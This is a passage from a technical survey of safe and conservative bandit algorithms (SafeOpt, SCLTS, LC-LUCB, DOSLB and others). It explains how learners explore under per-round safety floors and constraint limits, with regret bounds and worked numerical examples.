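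The learner can never reach some safe settings. A step is never longer than the shortest distance over which comfort could fall to the floor, so the learner cannot jump across a painful range to a comfortable one beyond it. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt only with the best setting a chain of such steps can reach. They prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt gets within ε of that setting without breaking the floor, in a number of rounds that grows with the size of the reachable region divided by ε². The guarantee fails if the assumed limit on how fast comfort changes is too low.

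*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, a later version of SafeOpt that first enlarges the safe region and only then looks for the best setting inside it. In a clinical trial of spinal cord stimulation, for example, researchers might ask patients only about comfort in the first stage, without measuring whether the treatment works. When the researchers used StageOpt to choose stimulation for patients, it explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better strategy. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to flying robots, with the existing controller settings as the safe start and a minimum level of performance as the floor.

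These guarantees concern the setting the learner finally recommends, and they don't limit the reward it loses on the way. The linear model makes it possible to bound that loss. When the set of possible actions has no holes or dents, the model also removes the problem of unreachable regions, because the actions that meet a linear floor all lie on one side of a flat boundary. A trial near the baseline also provides information about actions far away.

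### Mixing a small trial into the baseline

Khezeli and Bitar turned this idea into an algorithm for linear rewards, and Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, refined it. Let x_b be the baseline action and r its known expected reward. The floor requires every action to earn at least (1 − α)r. When the learner cannot yet show that anything better is safe, it plays the conservative action

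x = (1 − ρ)·x_b + ρ·ζ,

where ζ is a random vector of length at most 1 that averages zero and varies in every direction. The mixing weight ρ sets the size of the trial.

The floor determines how large ρ can be. The parameter θ has length at most S, so the random part ζ, played alone, could earn as little as −S. The conservative action therefore earns at least (1 − ρ)r − ρS. This is no lower than (1 − α)r if ρ(r + S) ≤ αr, or

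ρ ≤ αr/(S + r).

The numerator is the loss the floor permits, and the denominator is the most the learner could lose by playing ζ instead of the baseline. For r = 0.5, S = 1 and α = 0.1, these are 0.05 and 1.5, so ρ is at most 1/30. With α = 0.05, it is at most 1/60.

Khezeli and Bitar's formula has the same form. If the possible actions fill a disc of radius 1, it caps ρ at (b₀ − b)/(2S), where b₀ is the baseline's guaranteed reward and b is the floor. The denominator is now 2S because two points in the disc can be up to 2 apart.

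The guarantee holds for every draw of ζ, so an unlucky draw cannot put a patient below the floor. This is stronger than the guarantee of EpsMix, which could run a bad policy for a whole episode after a coin toss. But the guarantee requires actions that the learner can mix in any proportion, such as doses of several drugs. It would not apply to a company choosing among five separate web pages, because the company cannot blend them.

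### Why information falls with the square

The Gram matrix V records how much the learner knows about each direction. A conservative round adds xxᵀ to it, which on average is

(1 − ρ)²·x_b x_bᵀ + ρ²·E[ζζᵀ].

The products of x_b and ζ drop out because ζ averages zero. The first term can be large, but it adds information only about the direction of the baseline, so everything the learner finds out about other directions comes from the second term. If σ² is the variance of ζ in the direction where it varies least, the smallest eigenvalue of V grows by about ρ²σ² per round. For a unit vector that points in all d directions equally often, σ² is 1/d.

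A permitted trial therefore gives 1/900 as much information as a full-size one at α = 0.1, and 1/3,600 as much at α = 0.05. If 100 full-size trials would measure an effect accurately enough, the learner needs 90,000 permitted trials at α = 0.1 and 360,000 at α = 0.05.

The square comes from the requirement that every single action be acceptable. Suppose the learner instead played the baseline in 29 rounds out of 30 and ζ in the remaining one. Even if every trial of ζ gave a reward of −1, the average reward would be 0.45, which is the floor at α = 0.1. The average information per round would be 1/30 of the full amount, 30 times as much as from the mixed actions. A cumulative floor permits such full-size trials once the learner has accumulated enough reward above the floor. Halving α then halves the number of trials but not their size, whereas under a per-round floor it halves the size of every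 trial and so cuts the information to a quarter.

### When the learner may leave the baseline

Moradipari and colleagues' main algorithm, SCLTS, combines these small trials with Thompson sampling, an alternative to UCB. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws a plausible parameter at random and plays the action that would be best if that parameter were true. Each round has four steps.

1. Estimate θ by least squares and compute the confidence set, with β as its radius.
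2. Find all actions whose reward is at least (1 − α)r under every parameter in the confidence set. These are the certified actions.
3. Draw a random parameter near the estimate and find the certified action that is best for it.
4. Play that action if one exists and the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least (2Lβ/(κ + αr))². Otherwise play the conservative action.

Here L is the greatest length of any action, and κ is the baseline's shortfall from the best action (Δ₀ in earlier sections).

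At the start, the learner cannot certify any action as safe, not even the baseline, whose reward it knows. The confidence set uses only the noisy rewards seen so far, so before there is any data it includes parameters under which every action falls below the floor. The conservative action doesn't need to be certified from data, because the limit on ρ already makes it safe.

The eigenvalue test in step 4 answers the difficulty that UCB's proof met under a hard floor, where the best action may not be available to the learner. The margin of error for an action of length L is at most βL/√λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of V. The estimate of the best action's reward may be too low by this amount, and the pessimistic value then subtracts the margin once more. The best action earns r + κ, so its pessimistic value is at least

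r + κ − 2βL/√λ_min.

The learner can certify the best action if this is at least (1 − α)r. That requires 2βL/√λ_min to be at most κ + αr, which rearranges into the eigenvalue test. Once the test succeeds, the best action is available and the usual analysis of Thompson sampling applies almost unchanged. The paper's second algorithm, SCLUCB, uses the most optimistic parameter instead of a random one. Its regret bound is lower by a factor of about √d, but choosing an action takes much more computation.

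The sum κ + αr is the distance between the best action and the floor, which later work calls the safety gap. It can't be zero here, because the floor lies below the baseline and the best action is at least as good as the baseline.

### Counting the conservative rounds

The learner starts with almost no information and gains about ρ²σ² per conservative round in the direction it knows least about. Dividing the eigenvalue that the test requires by this rate gives the number of conservative rounds,

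n ≈ 4L²β²/(ρ²σ²(κ + αr)²).

Substituting the largest permitted ρ gives

n ≈ 4L²β²(S + r)²/(σ²·α²r²·(κ + αr)²).

The full theorem adds two terms to allow for unlucky draws of ζ, and both also grow as 1/ρ². The bound depends on the horizon T through β², which is of order d·log T, so the number of conservative rounds grows only logarithmically with T.

The effect of α depends on how good the baseline is. If the baseline is clearly worse than the best action, κ is clearly positive, a small α hardly changes κ + αr, and n grows as 1/α². If κ is near zero, the last factor contributes another 1/α², and n grows as 1/α⁴. Moradipari and colleagues summarise their result as 1/(α⁴κ) for every baseline. This summary is too pessimistic when κ is clearly positive, and it becomes infinite as κ approaches zero, while the formula in their theorem stays finite.

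Each conservative round loses at most κ + ρ(r + S) compared with the best action. At the largest permitted ρ, this is κ + αr, which cancels one of the two factors of κ + αr in n. The regret from conservative rounds is therefore at most about

4L²β²(S + r)²/(σ²·α²r²·(κ + αr)).

It grows as 1/α² if κ is clearly positive and as 1/α³ if κ is near zero. The table below gives the leading terms for r = 0.5, S = 1, L = 1 and two features, with rounds and regret in multiples of β².

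| α | Largest ρ | Information per trial | Rounds, κ = 0.1 | Regret, κ = 0.1 | Rounds, κ = 0 | Regret, κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/15 | 1/225 | 45,000 | 9,000 | 180,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.1 | 1/30 | 1/900 | 320,000 | 48,000 | 2,880,000 | 144,000 |
| 0.05 | 1/60 | 1/3,600 | 1,843,200 | 230,400 | 46,080,000 | 1,152,000 |

When the baseline is clearly improvable, the bound on the loss from a cumulative floor grows only as 1/α. The bound for CLUCB, the linear algorithm with a surplus rule, has the factor κ/(αr(αr + κ)), where the per-round bound has (S + r)²/(α²r²(αr + κ)). At α = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, the per-round factor is 450 times as large, and the ratio doubles whenever α is halved. Both are upper bounds, so the ratio between the losses a company would see in practice may be different.

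Baseline quality also has the opposite effect under the per-round rule. A baseline that is already the best action adds no regret under a cumulative floor, but the table for the per-round rule shows higher regret for such a baseline (κ = 0) than for one with κ = 0.1. A perfect baseline lies close to the floor, so the learner needs a very accurate estimate before it can certify the best action. Until then, its small random changes add regret in every round.

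The learner also needs a lower bound on κ to run the eigenvalue test. Moradipari and colleagues suggest using zero if none is available. This is safe, but in the table's example with α = 0.1 and a true κ of 0.1, it increases the number of conservative rounds from 320,000 to 2,880,000 and the regret ninefold. A baseline policy that is perfect for some visitors and poor for others causes the same problem, as it did for CLUCB.

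Two other kinds of missing knowledge matter less. If the learner doesn't know what the baseline earns, it can use an optimistic estimate, as under a cumulative floor. The required eigenvalue then rises by a factor of (2 − α)², which is less than 4. The floor may also apply to something other than reward, such as a patient's comfort when the reward is the success of the therapy. As long as the learner receives a noisy reading of both after every action, the same trials inform it about both, and the count keeps the same form.

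### From √T forced trials to log T

Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm, SEGE, uses the same kind of conservative action but needs it in about √T rounds, because in the other rounds it plays the greedy action, the best one according to the current estimate. Greedy actions aren't chosen to reduce uncertainty, so SEGE has to ensure that it keeps gathering information. It plays the greedy action only if the action's pessimistic value meets the floor and the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least c√t, where c is a constant that the user chooses.

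The eigenvalue target c√t balances the losses from greedy rounds against those from conservative rounds. Khezeli and Bitar assume that the possible actions fill an ellipsoid, so a small error in the estimate moves the greedy choice slightly along a curved surface, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. With an eigenvalue of c√t, the squared error is about 1/(c√t) up to logarithms, and the greedy losses add up to about √T/c. To keep the eigenvalue at c√t, the learner needs about c√T/(ρ²σ²) conservative rounds. Both losses are of order √T, so a target that grew more slowly or quickly would increase one of them.

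The floor therefore affects the main term of the regret. The best choice of c is proportional to ρ, which makes the total regret about √T/ρ. Halving α then doubles the regret at every horizon, much as BudgetFirst's strict saving rule multiplied the whole regret of an ordinary learner.

Thompson sampling and UCB already explore, so SCLTS and SCLUCB need the conservative action only to bring the best action into the certified set. The eigenvalue this requires grows like log T. After that, most of the regret comes from ordinary learning and is of order √T with or without a floor. Moradipari and colleagues thus move the regret caused by the floor from the main term to a logarithmic one.

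With a strict floor, this can take a very long time to help. In the table's example, with α = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, the floor's part of SCLUCB's bound is larger than the ordinary part until T reaches about ten million, even if β is only 1.

### What the simulations found

Khezeli and Bitar simulated a disc of actions with two features. The baseline earned 2.24, the best action earned 2.40, and the floor was 80% of the baseline, about 1.79. The permitted ρ was 0.224, much larger than in the examples above. SEGE stayed above the floor in every round of all 250 runs. CLUCB, whose floor applies only to the running total, fell below the per-round floor early on. SEGE's regret grew faster than CLUCB's at first, then slowed. With the constants in this test, the leading term of their theorem is about 20√T conservative rounds, or 2,000 of the first 10,000.

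Moradipari and colleagues compared their two algorithms, SCLTS and SCLUCB, with SEGE at α = 0.2, averaging over 100 runs. SEGE's regret grew faster in the early rounds and varied widely across random problems, while the regret of the other two varied little. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret of SCLTS fell as α rose, in line with the theory.

In one simulated problem, the baseline earns 0.5, the floor is 0.4 and the best action earns 0.64. SCLTS earned about 0.475 per round while it played conservative actions, then moved to better ones, and never fell below the floor. It switched within the first 3,000 rounds, much sooner than the proof suggests. With these numbers ρ is 1/15, and the test in the analysis requires the smallest eigenvalue to be at least 69, but 3,000 conservative rounds would raise it from 1 to less than 8. The simulated learner presumably used a looser test.

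A looser test would still be safe, because the learner plays only certified actions and conservative ones, and both respect the floor whatever the eigenvalue is. The test is there so that the researchers can bound the regret, and it may keep a learner at the baseline long after it could safely have tried something better.

### Larger steps in directions the learner knows

The bound ρ ≤ αr/(S + r) protects against the worst parameter that was possible before the first trial. The learner can rule out most of those parameters as it collects data, but ρ stays the same. When the data show that some other action earns at least as much as the baseline's guarantee, Khezeli and Bitar's SEGE algorithm explores around that action instead of the baseline, but still with the same ρ.

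The trials could also get larger. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5, the floor is 0.45, and the learner can add an amount ε of a second ingredient whose effect per unit, θ₂, is unknown. If the learner knows only that θ₂ lies between −1 and 1, ε can be at most 0.05. Once the data narrow the range to between −0.2 and 0.2, the learner can add or remove 0.25, and each trial gives 25 times as much information. If the range narrows to between 0.1 and 0.3, more of the ingredient can only help, and the floor no longer limits how much the learner adds.

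A rough calculation shows how many rounds this would save. Let w be the largest effect, in either direction, that the learner still considers possible. The permitted trial has size αr/w, so it adds information (αr/w)². To halve w, the learner has to add about 3β²/w² to its information, which takes about 3β²/(αr)² rounds. This number doesn't depend on w, so each halving takes equally long, whereas with trials of a fixed size each halving takes four times as long as the one before. Even for a nearly perfect baseline, the total number of rounds would grow like 1/α² times a logarithm instead of 1/α⁴.

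SCLTS can make such growing steps when it plays certified actions, which probably explains why it did so much better in simulation than in theory. The proofs leave out this gain because their argument starts only once the learner has enough information about every direction. Moradipari and colleagues point out that only the direction of the best action matters for regret, but that direction is not known in advance. They give no lower bound on the number of conservative rounds. Information grows as ρ² for any trial of a fixed size, but the much larger figures in the table also depend on never increasing that size.

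### Sharing what small trials teach

If each permitted trial gives little information, several learners can pool their data. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) studies J related tasks, such as recommending films to J groups of users. Each task has its own parameter with d entries, but all the parameters are combinations of the same k patterns, where k is much smaller than d or J. With 100 tasks, 100 features and two patterns, separate learners have to estimate 10,000 numbers. Together they have to estimate only about 400 (200 for the patterns and two for each task).

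The algorithm first plays conservative actions of the form (1 − ρ)x_b + ρζ in every task. It then estimates the shared patterns from the combined data, alternating between improving the patterns and refitting each task's own weights. After that, it plays greedily in every task and occasionally updates the estimates. The first phase takes about dk²/J rounds per task, ignoring constants that may be large, as long as this is more than about k plus some logarithms. A learner working on one task alone needs at least d rounds to try every direction once.

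Lin and Moothedath state that the regret over T rounds is of order √(kJT), compared with dJ√T for separate learners. For J = 100 tasks, d = 100 features and k = 2 patterns, this would be about 700 times smaller. But the bound also contains a factor that measures the overall size of the task parameters. If the rewards in each task have a fixed size, this factor must grow at least like √(J/k), so the total is at least of order J√T. The improvement is then about 100 times, and the regret grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

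The theory also avoids the main difficulty of a per-round floor by assuming that the features of every action, including the baseline, are independent, normally distributed random numbers. A baseline that varies this much already provides information about every direction, and the theorems allow ρ = 0. The assumption may be realistic for a website whose visitors differ greatly, and such a site might need no artificial trials, but it doesn't describe a hospital that gives every patient the same standard dose. Lin and Moothedath make the same assumption for the actions that the learner later picks greedily, and acknowledge that it is restrictive.

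They tested the algorithm on synthetic data and MovieLens film ratings. Their shared learner always met the floor, as did SCLTS run separately on each task, and the shared learner had lower regret. Two methods that did not enforce the floor broke it many times. But the noise in these tests had a standard deviation of only 0.001. A trial with ρ = 1/30 can change the reward by more than 30 times that amount, so even one small trial is informative. Small trials slow learning only when noise hides their effects, so these experiments are weak evidence of how much sharing would help under a strict floor.

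## 2019 to 2026: When the best action lies on the limit

The safety gap is the distance between the best permitted action and the limit. A floor set below the baseline's reward leaves such a gap, but a limit on some other quantity often does not. If a higher dose of a drug works better but is also more toxic, the best permitted dose is the one whose toxicity exactly reaches the limit. An operator who wants to run a power grid cheaply may load some lines as heavily as the rules allow. In such cases, no amount of data can rule out that the best action is slightly over the limit, so a learner that must be certain of staying within the limit can approach the best action but never choose it.

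Amani and colleagues showed in 2019 that an algorithm can still learn when the safety gap, Δ, is zero, but their regret bound for that case grows faster than √T.

### Learning the limit before approaching it

Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases. In the first T′ rounds, the learner plays random actions of small length ε, which respect the limit under every parameter it considers possible at the start. In the remaining rounds, it chooses optimistically among the actions it can certify as safe from the data. The learner loses reward when it can't certify the best action, and Amani and colleagues call this loss the "regret of safety". The learner gives up reward in the first phase to reduce this loss in the second.

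Each trial adds information of only about ε²/d, so after T′ trials the margin of error for an action of length 1 is about 1/(ε√T′), ignoring the dimension d, constants and logarithms.

If the gap Δ is positive, the learner can certify the best action once this margin is smaller than Δ, which takes about 1/(ε²Δ²) rounds. From then on, the regret of safety is zero and the learner does as well as an ordinary linear bandit algorithm, with regret of order √T. The exploration phase hardly depends on the horizon T, so its share of the total regret shrinks as T grows.

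If the gap is zero, the learner has to shrink the best action until even its pessimistic cost is within the limit. This loses an amount proportional to the margin of error in every remaining round, or about T/(ε√T′) in total. The exploration phase itself loses about T′. A longer phase raises the second loss and lowers the first, and the sum is smallest, up to a constant, when the two are equal:

T′ = T/(ε√T′), which gives T′ = (T/ε)^(2/3).

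The regret is of the same order. Over a million rounds, the learner explores for 10,000 rounds if ε is 1 and for about 46,000 if ε is 0.1. An ordinary learner's total regret would be about 1,000 on the same scale.

| Safety gap Δ | Exploration rounds, ε = 1 | Exploration rounds, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 46,000 |

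A very small gap does not help the learner within a fixed horizon. At ε = 0.1, the learner does better to treat any gap below about 0.046 as zero. With Δ = 0.01, for example, it would need all million rounds to certify the best action.

The zero-gap figures are also too low for a strict limit. If the limit is c and doing nothing has zero cost, lowering the cost of an action at the limit by w means scaling the action down by a fraction of about w/c. The theorem of Amani and colleagues includes this factor of 1/c. With both c and ε equal to 0.1, the exploration phase grows to about 215,000 rounds, more than a fifth of the horizon.

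The learner needs the gap, or at least a lower bound on it, to decide when to stop exploring. A variant called GSLUCB estimates such a bound as the data arrive and stops exploring once it has done so for long enough under the current estimate. Amani and colleagues did not analyse its regret separately, but in a simulation with a positive gap it performed nearly as well as the version that was given the gap. In another simulation, leaving out the exploration phase made regret grow much faster.

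The slow rate may arise because the learner in their model, unusually, never observes the limited quantity ⟨Bx, θ⟩, where B is a known matrix, and must infer it from the loss ⟨x, θ⟩. Once the learner settles on an action x, it collects plenty of data about the direction x but perhaps very little about Bx, so it may stop learning how close it is to the limit. Amani and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) here, and no published lower bound appears to settle the question.

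### Reaching √T without a gap

Results differ when the learner gets a noisy reading of both the reward and the cost after every action. Moradipari and colleagues reached regret of order √T in this setting with Safe-LTS, a Thompson sampling algorithm for problems where doing nothing is safe. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) extended a 2021 method that uses upper confidence bounds and can start from any known safe action.

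Their algorithm, LC-LUCB, takes the cost c₀ and reward r₀ of the safe starting action as inputs. The limit is τ, so this action's slack is s = τ − c₀. (Their paper uses "safety gap" for this slack instead of for Δ.) The learner must also be able to play any mixture of the safe action and another action, as it can with doses.

Suppose that the best action costs exactly τ and that the learner knows this cost to within a margin w. The pessimistic cost may then be as high as τ + 2w, which is too high to certify. But the learner can certify a mixture that puts weight γ on the best action and 1 − γ on the safe one, provided that

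(1 − γ)c₀ + γ(τ + 2w) ≤ τ.

The largest such weight is γ = s/(s + 2w). If the best action earns r*, the mixture earns (1 − γ)(r* − r₀) less. LC-LUCB makes up for this by multiplying the width of every reward interval by a factor A, which adds a bonus of at least γ(A − 1)w to the mixture's optimistic reward. The bonus covers the shortfall if

A ≥ 1 + 2(r* − r₀)/s.

The required factor no longer depends on the margin w, so one fixed value works in every round. For example, if the slack is 0.1 and the best action earns 0.5 more than the safe one, A is 11. When w is 0.05, the mixture puts half its weight on the best action and earns 0.25 less than that action would. The bonus is ½ × 10 × 0.05 = 0.25, which equals the shortfall.

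The learner plays the certified action with the highest optimistic reward. That value is at least the mixture's, and so at least the true reward of the best action. This restores the step where UCB's proof failed under a hard limit. The loss in each round is again at most the width of the reward interval, which is now A times as wide, so the regret is of order A·d√T up to logarithms. The cost intervals keep their normal width, so the extra optimism does not weaken the safety guarantee.

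LC-LUCB needs no separate exploration phase. The extra optimism keeps the learner from choosing a familiar, mediocre action over a shrunken version of the best one. Each play of the shrunken version also measures the cost in the best action's direction, so w falls and the next mixture can move closer to the limit.

Pacchiano and colleagues say their rate does not carry over directly to the problem of Amani and colleagues, except in special cases such as when B is the identity matrix. Their proof relies on the learner becoming more certain about an action's reward and cost at the same time. When the learner must infer the cost from Bx, playing x may improve only its knowledge of the reward.

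If the learner starts without knowing r₀ and c₀, it can play the safe action until it has estimated both well enough. This adds regret of about (1 − r₀)/s² or 1/(1 − r₀), whichever is larger, multiplied by a logarithm. Pacchiano and colleagues ran simulations with ten features and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, averaging only ten runs for each. LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS at every limit, and learning was slowest under the strictest limit.

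### How much of the price comes from the slack

The factor A grows as one over the slack, and Safe-LTS has a similar factor. Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the horizon is long enough, then for every algorithm there is a problem in which its regret is at least the larger of

d√T/(8e²) and (1 − r₀)/(21s²),

where 8e² is about 59. The second term has a simple explanation. At the start, a trial can differ from the safe action only by about the slack, and information grows with the square of a trial's size. The learner therefore needs on the order of 1/s² trials, each of which earns little more than r₀.

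This lower bound is much weaker than the upper bound. With two features, a million rounds and r₀ = 0.5, the slack affects the lower bound only when s is below about 0.027. At s = 0.1, the second term is 2.4 and the first is 34, whereas LC-LUCB's bound multiplies the whole √T term by 11. The theorem shows that a small slack must cause some regret, but not that the slack has to multiply √T. If the slack is only about 1/√T and the safe action earns at most half the maximum, then in the worst case regret grows in proportion to T and learning is impossible.

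Pacchiano and colleagues left open whether the square in 1/s² is the right dependence. No later paper appears to have settled this either.

### Choosing a direction, then a distance

LC-LUCB widens every reward interval by the same factor, even when the limit hardly restricts the learner. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, avoid this by treating an action's direction and distance as separate choices. If doing nothing is safe, the best action always goes as far as possible in its direction, so the learner has to find the right direction and how far it can go.

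Their algorithm, ROFUL, picks the action with the highest optimistic reward among those that would be safe under at least one plausible parameter. That action may break the limit, so the learner keeps its direction and scales it back towards zero until it is certainly safe. For a drug cocktail, this means choosing the mix of drugs optimistically, then lowering the dose until it is certainly safe. The general bound is still of order d√T divided by the limit, but in simulations ROFUL did better than the fixed-factor method when the limit was less restrictive.

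The separation helps more when one direction is clearly best. If every action in another direction earns at least g less than the best action, ROFUL chooses a wrong direction only about d²/g² times, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the limit. A version that is given g can then fix the direction and adjust only the distance, reducing regret to order d²/g + √T. With 20 features, g = 0.1 and a million rounds, this is about 5,000, compared with 20,000 for d√T. A second algorithm, for problems with finitely many directions, has regret of order √(dT), or about 4,500 here. Regret of order √T remains even when the direction is known, because the learner still has to locate the limit.

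How much a cautious learner loses also depends on the shape of the permitted region. The learner stays a certain distance inside the boundary, which keeps it further from the best action when that action is at a sharp corner than when it is on a smooth edge. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, measure this effect with a quantity called sharpness. They shrink the region to the points that stay inside it after any error of up to a given size. Sharpness is the greatest distance from a point of the original region to the nearest point of the shrunken one.

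For an error of 0.1, the sharpness of a disc is 0.1. The corner of a square is about 0.14 from the nearest point of the shrunken square, and a 30-degree corner is about 0.39 away. The best action often sits in a corner when several limits apply at once, such as limits on liver damage and blood pressure. At a 30-degree corner, a learner may lose almost four times as much as the size of its error suggests. The theory guarantees regret that grows more slowly than T for every convex region, and in simulations the sharpness of the region affected how well the algorithm did.

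### The case for small breaches

All these methods lose reward because the limit is uncertain. Suppose a drug's best dose is exactly at the limit. After t patients, the learner knows where the limit is to within about 1/√t, so the next dose will be too low or too high by about that much. Added up over T patients, these errors come to about 2√T. A cautious learner always doses too low and loses benefit, while a bold one doses too high and breaks the limit.

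Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, prove that for every method there is a problem in which either the regret or the total breach is at least of order √T. This is true even of problems in which a learner that knew the limits would have regret of only order log²T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove a similar bound for guaranteed revenue. A learner loses reward if its belief is too pessimistic and breaks the guarantee if its belief is too optimistic, and in the worst case the two losses together are at least of order √T.

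Chen and colleagues' doubly optimistic algorithm, DOSLB, accepts breaches of the limit rather than giving up reward. It excludes only actions that break the limit under every plausible parameter, so the best permitted action always remains available. The optimum of a linear problem lies at one of finitely many corners where several limits meet. DOSLB loses reward mainly when it aims at the wrong corner, which happens only about log²T times in T rounds. When it aims at the right one, it overshoots the limit slightly and earns at least about as much as the best permitted action. Its regret is of order log²T and its total breach is of order √T. If the breach in round t is about 1/√t, the total over a million rounds is about 2,000, or 0.002 per round on average, and breaches larger than 0.01 occur mostly in the first 10,000 rounds.

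*Constrained learning in the bandit setting* (Chen, 2024) shows that both quantities can be logarithmic for separate arms. Each arm is either clearly over the limit or not, so the learner can soon drop the bad ones. In the linear model, the √T arises because the learner can always move a little closer to the boundary.

Chen and colleagues give two practical arguments for accepting the breach. First, harm usually increases gradually. If doctors consider a certain drop in a liver score safe, a very slightly larger drop affects the patient almost identically, and engineers already build generous safety factors into their components. Second, these limits apply to averages. Even a dose whose average toxicity is within the limit will harm some patients, and a tiny increase in the average hardly changes how many.

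The first argument fails when harm begins abruptly at the limit. If a power line trips as soon as its load exceeds the limit, a breach of 0.001 is as bad as a breach of 0.1, so what matters is how often the learner exceeds the limit, not the total breach. DOSLB does badly by that measure. It deliberately underestimates the quantity being limited and chooses actions whose estimate reaches the limit, so whenever the limit restricts its choice, the true value is at or above the limit in almost every round.

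Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, make the same objection using self-driving cars, which must never run a red light or endanger a pedestrian. A car whose total breach grows more slowly than T could still do both. In the clinical trial that Chen and colleagues use as their main example, there is also the problem that a small group of early patients bears most of the risk, because the largest breaches come at the beginning, when the learner knows least.

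A designer can combine the two approaches by lowering the limit slightly, say by 0.01, and running DOSLB against the lowered limit. Chen and colleagues prove that the part of the breaches above any fixed tolerance adds up to only order log²T, so the total breach of the original limit would be small. But the learner would always aim 0.01 below the original limit. If that reduces its reward by 0.01 per round, it loses about 10,000 over a million rounds, roughly the same as LC-LUCB's bound with a slack of 0.1.

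Doubly optimistic methods have also been hard to compute. The known algorithms had to search over combinations of plausible limits, and one standard simplification still requires solving (2d)^(m+1) optimisation problems per round for d features and m limits, or 160,000 for ten features and three limits. Gangrade and Saligrama's method, COLTS, replaces this search with random draws. It draws one random vector, adds it to the estimated reward parameter and subtracts it from every estimated limit parameter. With constant probability, this makes the best action look both permitted and at least as good as it is. Repeating the draw about log T times per round and keeping the best result gives regret and total breach of order √(d³T).

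In the same framework, a learner that knows a safe action can avoid breaches altogether by scaling each COLTS choice back towards that action. The regret bound is then multiplied by 1 + (reward gap)/(slack), where the reward gap is how much less the safe action earns than the best one. With a reward gap of 0.5 and a slack of 0.1, the factor is 6.

Optimism about the limit is easier to defend when only the final recommendation has to be safe. Nobody relies on the trial choices, so the learner can test policies that turn out to break the limit. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints*, by Das and Basu, uses an optimistic estimate of the permitted set to identify a good, permitted policy with as few samples as possible.

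### Safety margins for policies over many steps

A constrained Markov decision process extends the usual model of reinforcement learning by giving each step a cost as well as a reward. The expected total cost of a policy must stay within a limit. The feasible margin ζ is how far the safest policy's expected total cost falls below that limit.

The margin ζ determines how much reward the learner can lose by aiming for a slightly stricter limit. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) bounds the loss per unit of tightening by 1/(ζ(1 − γ)), where the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later steps. The largest possible value of ζ is 1/(1 − γ), so the margin as a fraction of its maximum is m = ζ(1 − γ).

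Guaranteeing zero violation requires more samples. If the learner may violate the limit by up to ε, it only has to estimate rewards and costs to within about ε. If it may not violate the limit at all and its cost estimates are accurate to within η, it has to tighten the limit by about η, which may lose η/m in reward. To keep this loss below ε, it needs η = mε. The required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the error, so the learner needs about 1/m² times as many. That is 100 times as many for a margin of a tenth of the maximum and 10,000 times as many for a hundredth. This calculation assumes that the learner can sample any state and action in a simulator, and the guarantee covers the policy it finally recommends.

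A learner that must act while it learns can start with a wide margin and narrow it over time. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), the margin in episode t shrinks roughly as t^(−1/6), so after a million episodes it is still about a tenth of its initial size. The total violation then stays almost constant as the number of episodes T grows, even though episodes within the limit do not offset violations. The regret is of order T^(5/6), as is the sum of the margins. For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, while √T is 1,000.

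### Limits that change

The limits so far have been fixed, so a learner could eventually locate them, but some limits change over time, such as the safe distance between cars. Hamoud and colleagues guarantee that the learner never breaks a limit that changes by at most δ per round. The learner must know a safe action for the first round, and it sees the exact limit and loss functions after each action. Every round must also have an action that is inside the limit by at least G.

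The simplest version of their method solves the previous round's problem with the limit tightened by δ. Since the limit can move by at most δ, the resulting action is safe in the next round. Hamoud and colleagues also give a version that is easier to compute. They measure regret against the best permitted action in each round, which is a demanding comparison. They prove that this regret is of order √((V_f + V_g)T), where V_f and V_g are the total changes in the losses and the limits over T rounds, when the losses are strongly convex (they curve upwards everywhere). If the losses stay the same and the limit moves by up to 0.0001 per round, this expression is about 10,000 over a million rounds.

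The argument about mixing in a safe action gives a smaller bound for the simple version. The learner competes with the best action under a limit tightened by at most 2δ. Giving a weight of 2δ/G to an action with slack G is enough to meet the tightened limit. If the losses of any two actions differ by at most 1, this adds at most 2δ/G to the loss per round, plus an allowance for changes in the losses. As with a fixed limit, less slack means more regret. With G = 0.1 and fixed losses, the added loss totals at most 2,000 over the same million rounds.

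*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) shows why exact readings are essential when the limits change. Suppose the learner chooses a number between 0 and 1 and wants it to be as large as possible. In one world, the limit is always 0.5 and each reading is 0.1 too high or too low at random. In the other, the readings are exact but the limit jumps at random between 0.4 and 0.6. The learner gets the same data in both worlds. If it stays at 0.4, it loses 0.1 per round in the first world. If it moves to 0.5, it breaks the limit in half the rounds of the second.

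Aggarwal proves that in such a pair of worlds, either the regret or the total breach is at least T/30 after T rounds, which is over 33,000 in a million rounds. Even if the noise is normally distributed and the learner knows its size, the larger of regret and total breach must grow almost in proportion to T in the worst case. A fixed linear limit avoids this problem because the noise averages out while the limit does not move.

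A learner can still handle a limit on a running budget. Aggarwal measures the largest overspend over any run of consecutive rounds, which is the size of the battery or credit line the learner would need. Over T rounds, his algorithm keeps this overspend to order √(T·log T), about 3,700 for a million rounds, with regret of order √T. It does not require any action to be strictly inside the limit. With normally distributed noise, no algorithm with regret of order √T can keep the worst-case overspend below order √(T·log T).

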